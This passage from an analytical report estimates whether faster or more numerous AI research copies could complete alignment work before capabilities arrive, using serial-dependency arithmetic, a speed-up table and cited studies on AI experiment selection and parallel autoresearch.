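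This result depends on both chains consisting entirely of thinking. If three of the five years needed to build the system are experiments and training runs that cannot be sped up, researchers who think ten times as fast need 3.2 years to build it and 1.5 years to solve alignment. Concepts may take people decades to develop, but if that work is mostly thinking, higher serial speed shortens it more than it shortens work that has to wait for experiments. The need to raise a new generation of researchers would also disappear if each copy could start with everything the previous one had learned.

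Waiting for a result from outside the chain of thought is harder to avoid. One reply to *a note about differential technological development* suggests that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, may be serial and may advance faster with more capable models to study. Some alignment work would then have to wait for some capability work. Another reply rejects the assumption that capabilities will suddenly outrun the methods used to control them. If progress is more gradual, researchers can test their ideas on each model before the next arrives.

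People may also have to check the results. Joe Carlsmith's *can we safely automate alignment research* discusses how hard it is to evaluate automated alignment research, and counts a lack of time as an extremely serious way for it to fail, even with capable automated researchers. Suppose three of the 15 years of alignment work are checks that people have to do at human speed. Fast copies reduce the other 12 years to 1.2, so alignment takes 4.2 years, and the system that takes 3.2 years arrives first again. A million copies could write many more arguments for people to check, but this would help only if enough people could check them at the same time.

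Lines of research that don't build on one another can still be valuable as trial parallelism. Suppose each line takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others. A hundred lines pursued at once have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success within ten years. Pursuing such lines one after another would take 200 years on average to produce the first success. But even a million lines at once would take ten years if none can succeed sooner. The lines would also have to differ enough to fail for different reasons, and they may not if copies of one model pursue them all.

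Military planners have long considered when such duplication is worth its cost. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended trying several approaches at once when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a possible crash programme to build human-level AI. It argues that spending more can shorten the project when there are several promising approaches and experiments give quick feedback, but saves much less time when problems have to be solved in order.

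The argument that alignment needs serial time is therefore good evidence against relying on more copies of AI researchers, but weaker evidence against relying on faster ones. Nobody has drawn the dependency graph for alignment, and Soares's estimate relies on present concepts. A new idea could make the chain of dependent steps much shorter, or show that it is longer than anyone thought.

### Making the chain shorter again and again

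The opposing view is that researchers will keep finding ways to shorten the chain. They can think faster, choose better experiments, run smaller ones and redesign the work so that fewer steps have to wait. The bounds do not rule this out, because each change creates a different graph. To see how much it could achieve, suppose that the critical path of the 15-year programme has ten years of thinking and ten experiments of six months each, and that a million copies are available throughout:

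| Each change adds to those above it | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Better choices halve the number of experiments | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All but the last experiment take a tenth as long | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Thinking is a hundred times as fast | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The programme finishes almost 19 times faster, and none of the improvement comes from adding copies. Each change also affects how much time the next one saves. Thinking ten times as fast saves nine years at first, but another tenfold speedup saves less than one year.

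There is already evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight AI research tasks. They chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments one at a time on a single processor. On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score 2.3 times as fast as the best expert attempt, measured in processor time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

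This saves serial time, not hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. They found that this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. They designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to check, so progress may be slower where an experiment takes years or its result is ambiguous.

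Researchers can also run experiments in parallel instead of in several rounds. SkyPilot's *scaling autoresearch* describes an AI agent that improved a program for training a language model. With 16 processors, the agent tested six model widths in one round instead of six, then chose the best. It took about eight hours to reach a result that took 72 hours in a simulated run with one processor.

If both runs did the same work and the parallel schedule was greedy, the span was at least 3.7 hours, so this method could run at most about 19 times as fast on many processors as on one (this report's own arithmetic). The true limit may be higher, because the parallel agent probably did extra work by testing whole grids of combinations.

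Smaller experiments save time only if their results also hold at full size. If the last, full-length experiment in the table fails half the time and the team then has to repeat the whole programme, the expected time doubles, from 1.7 years to 3.4 with the slower thinkers. Simulations have the same weakness. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical reactions or living organisms require. They also expect better hypotheses to reduce the number of experiments, so a slow experiment limits the programme only if no faster one can answer the question.

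Surplus copies can help with all of this indirectly. If the original programme finishes in 15 years, it can keep at most 200 of the million researchers busy on average, so the others can look for a better simulator, a faster test or a different route to the result. That search has its own work and span. For example, a simulator might take two years to build and remove three years of experiments from the critical path. The programme then ends three years sooner if the simulator is ready before those experiments are due to start, but only one year sooner if they have to wait the full two years for it. Either saving will be smaller if another chain then becomes the longest.
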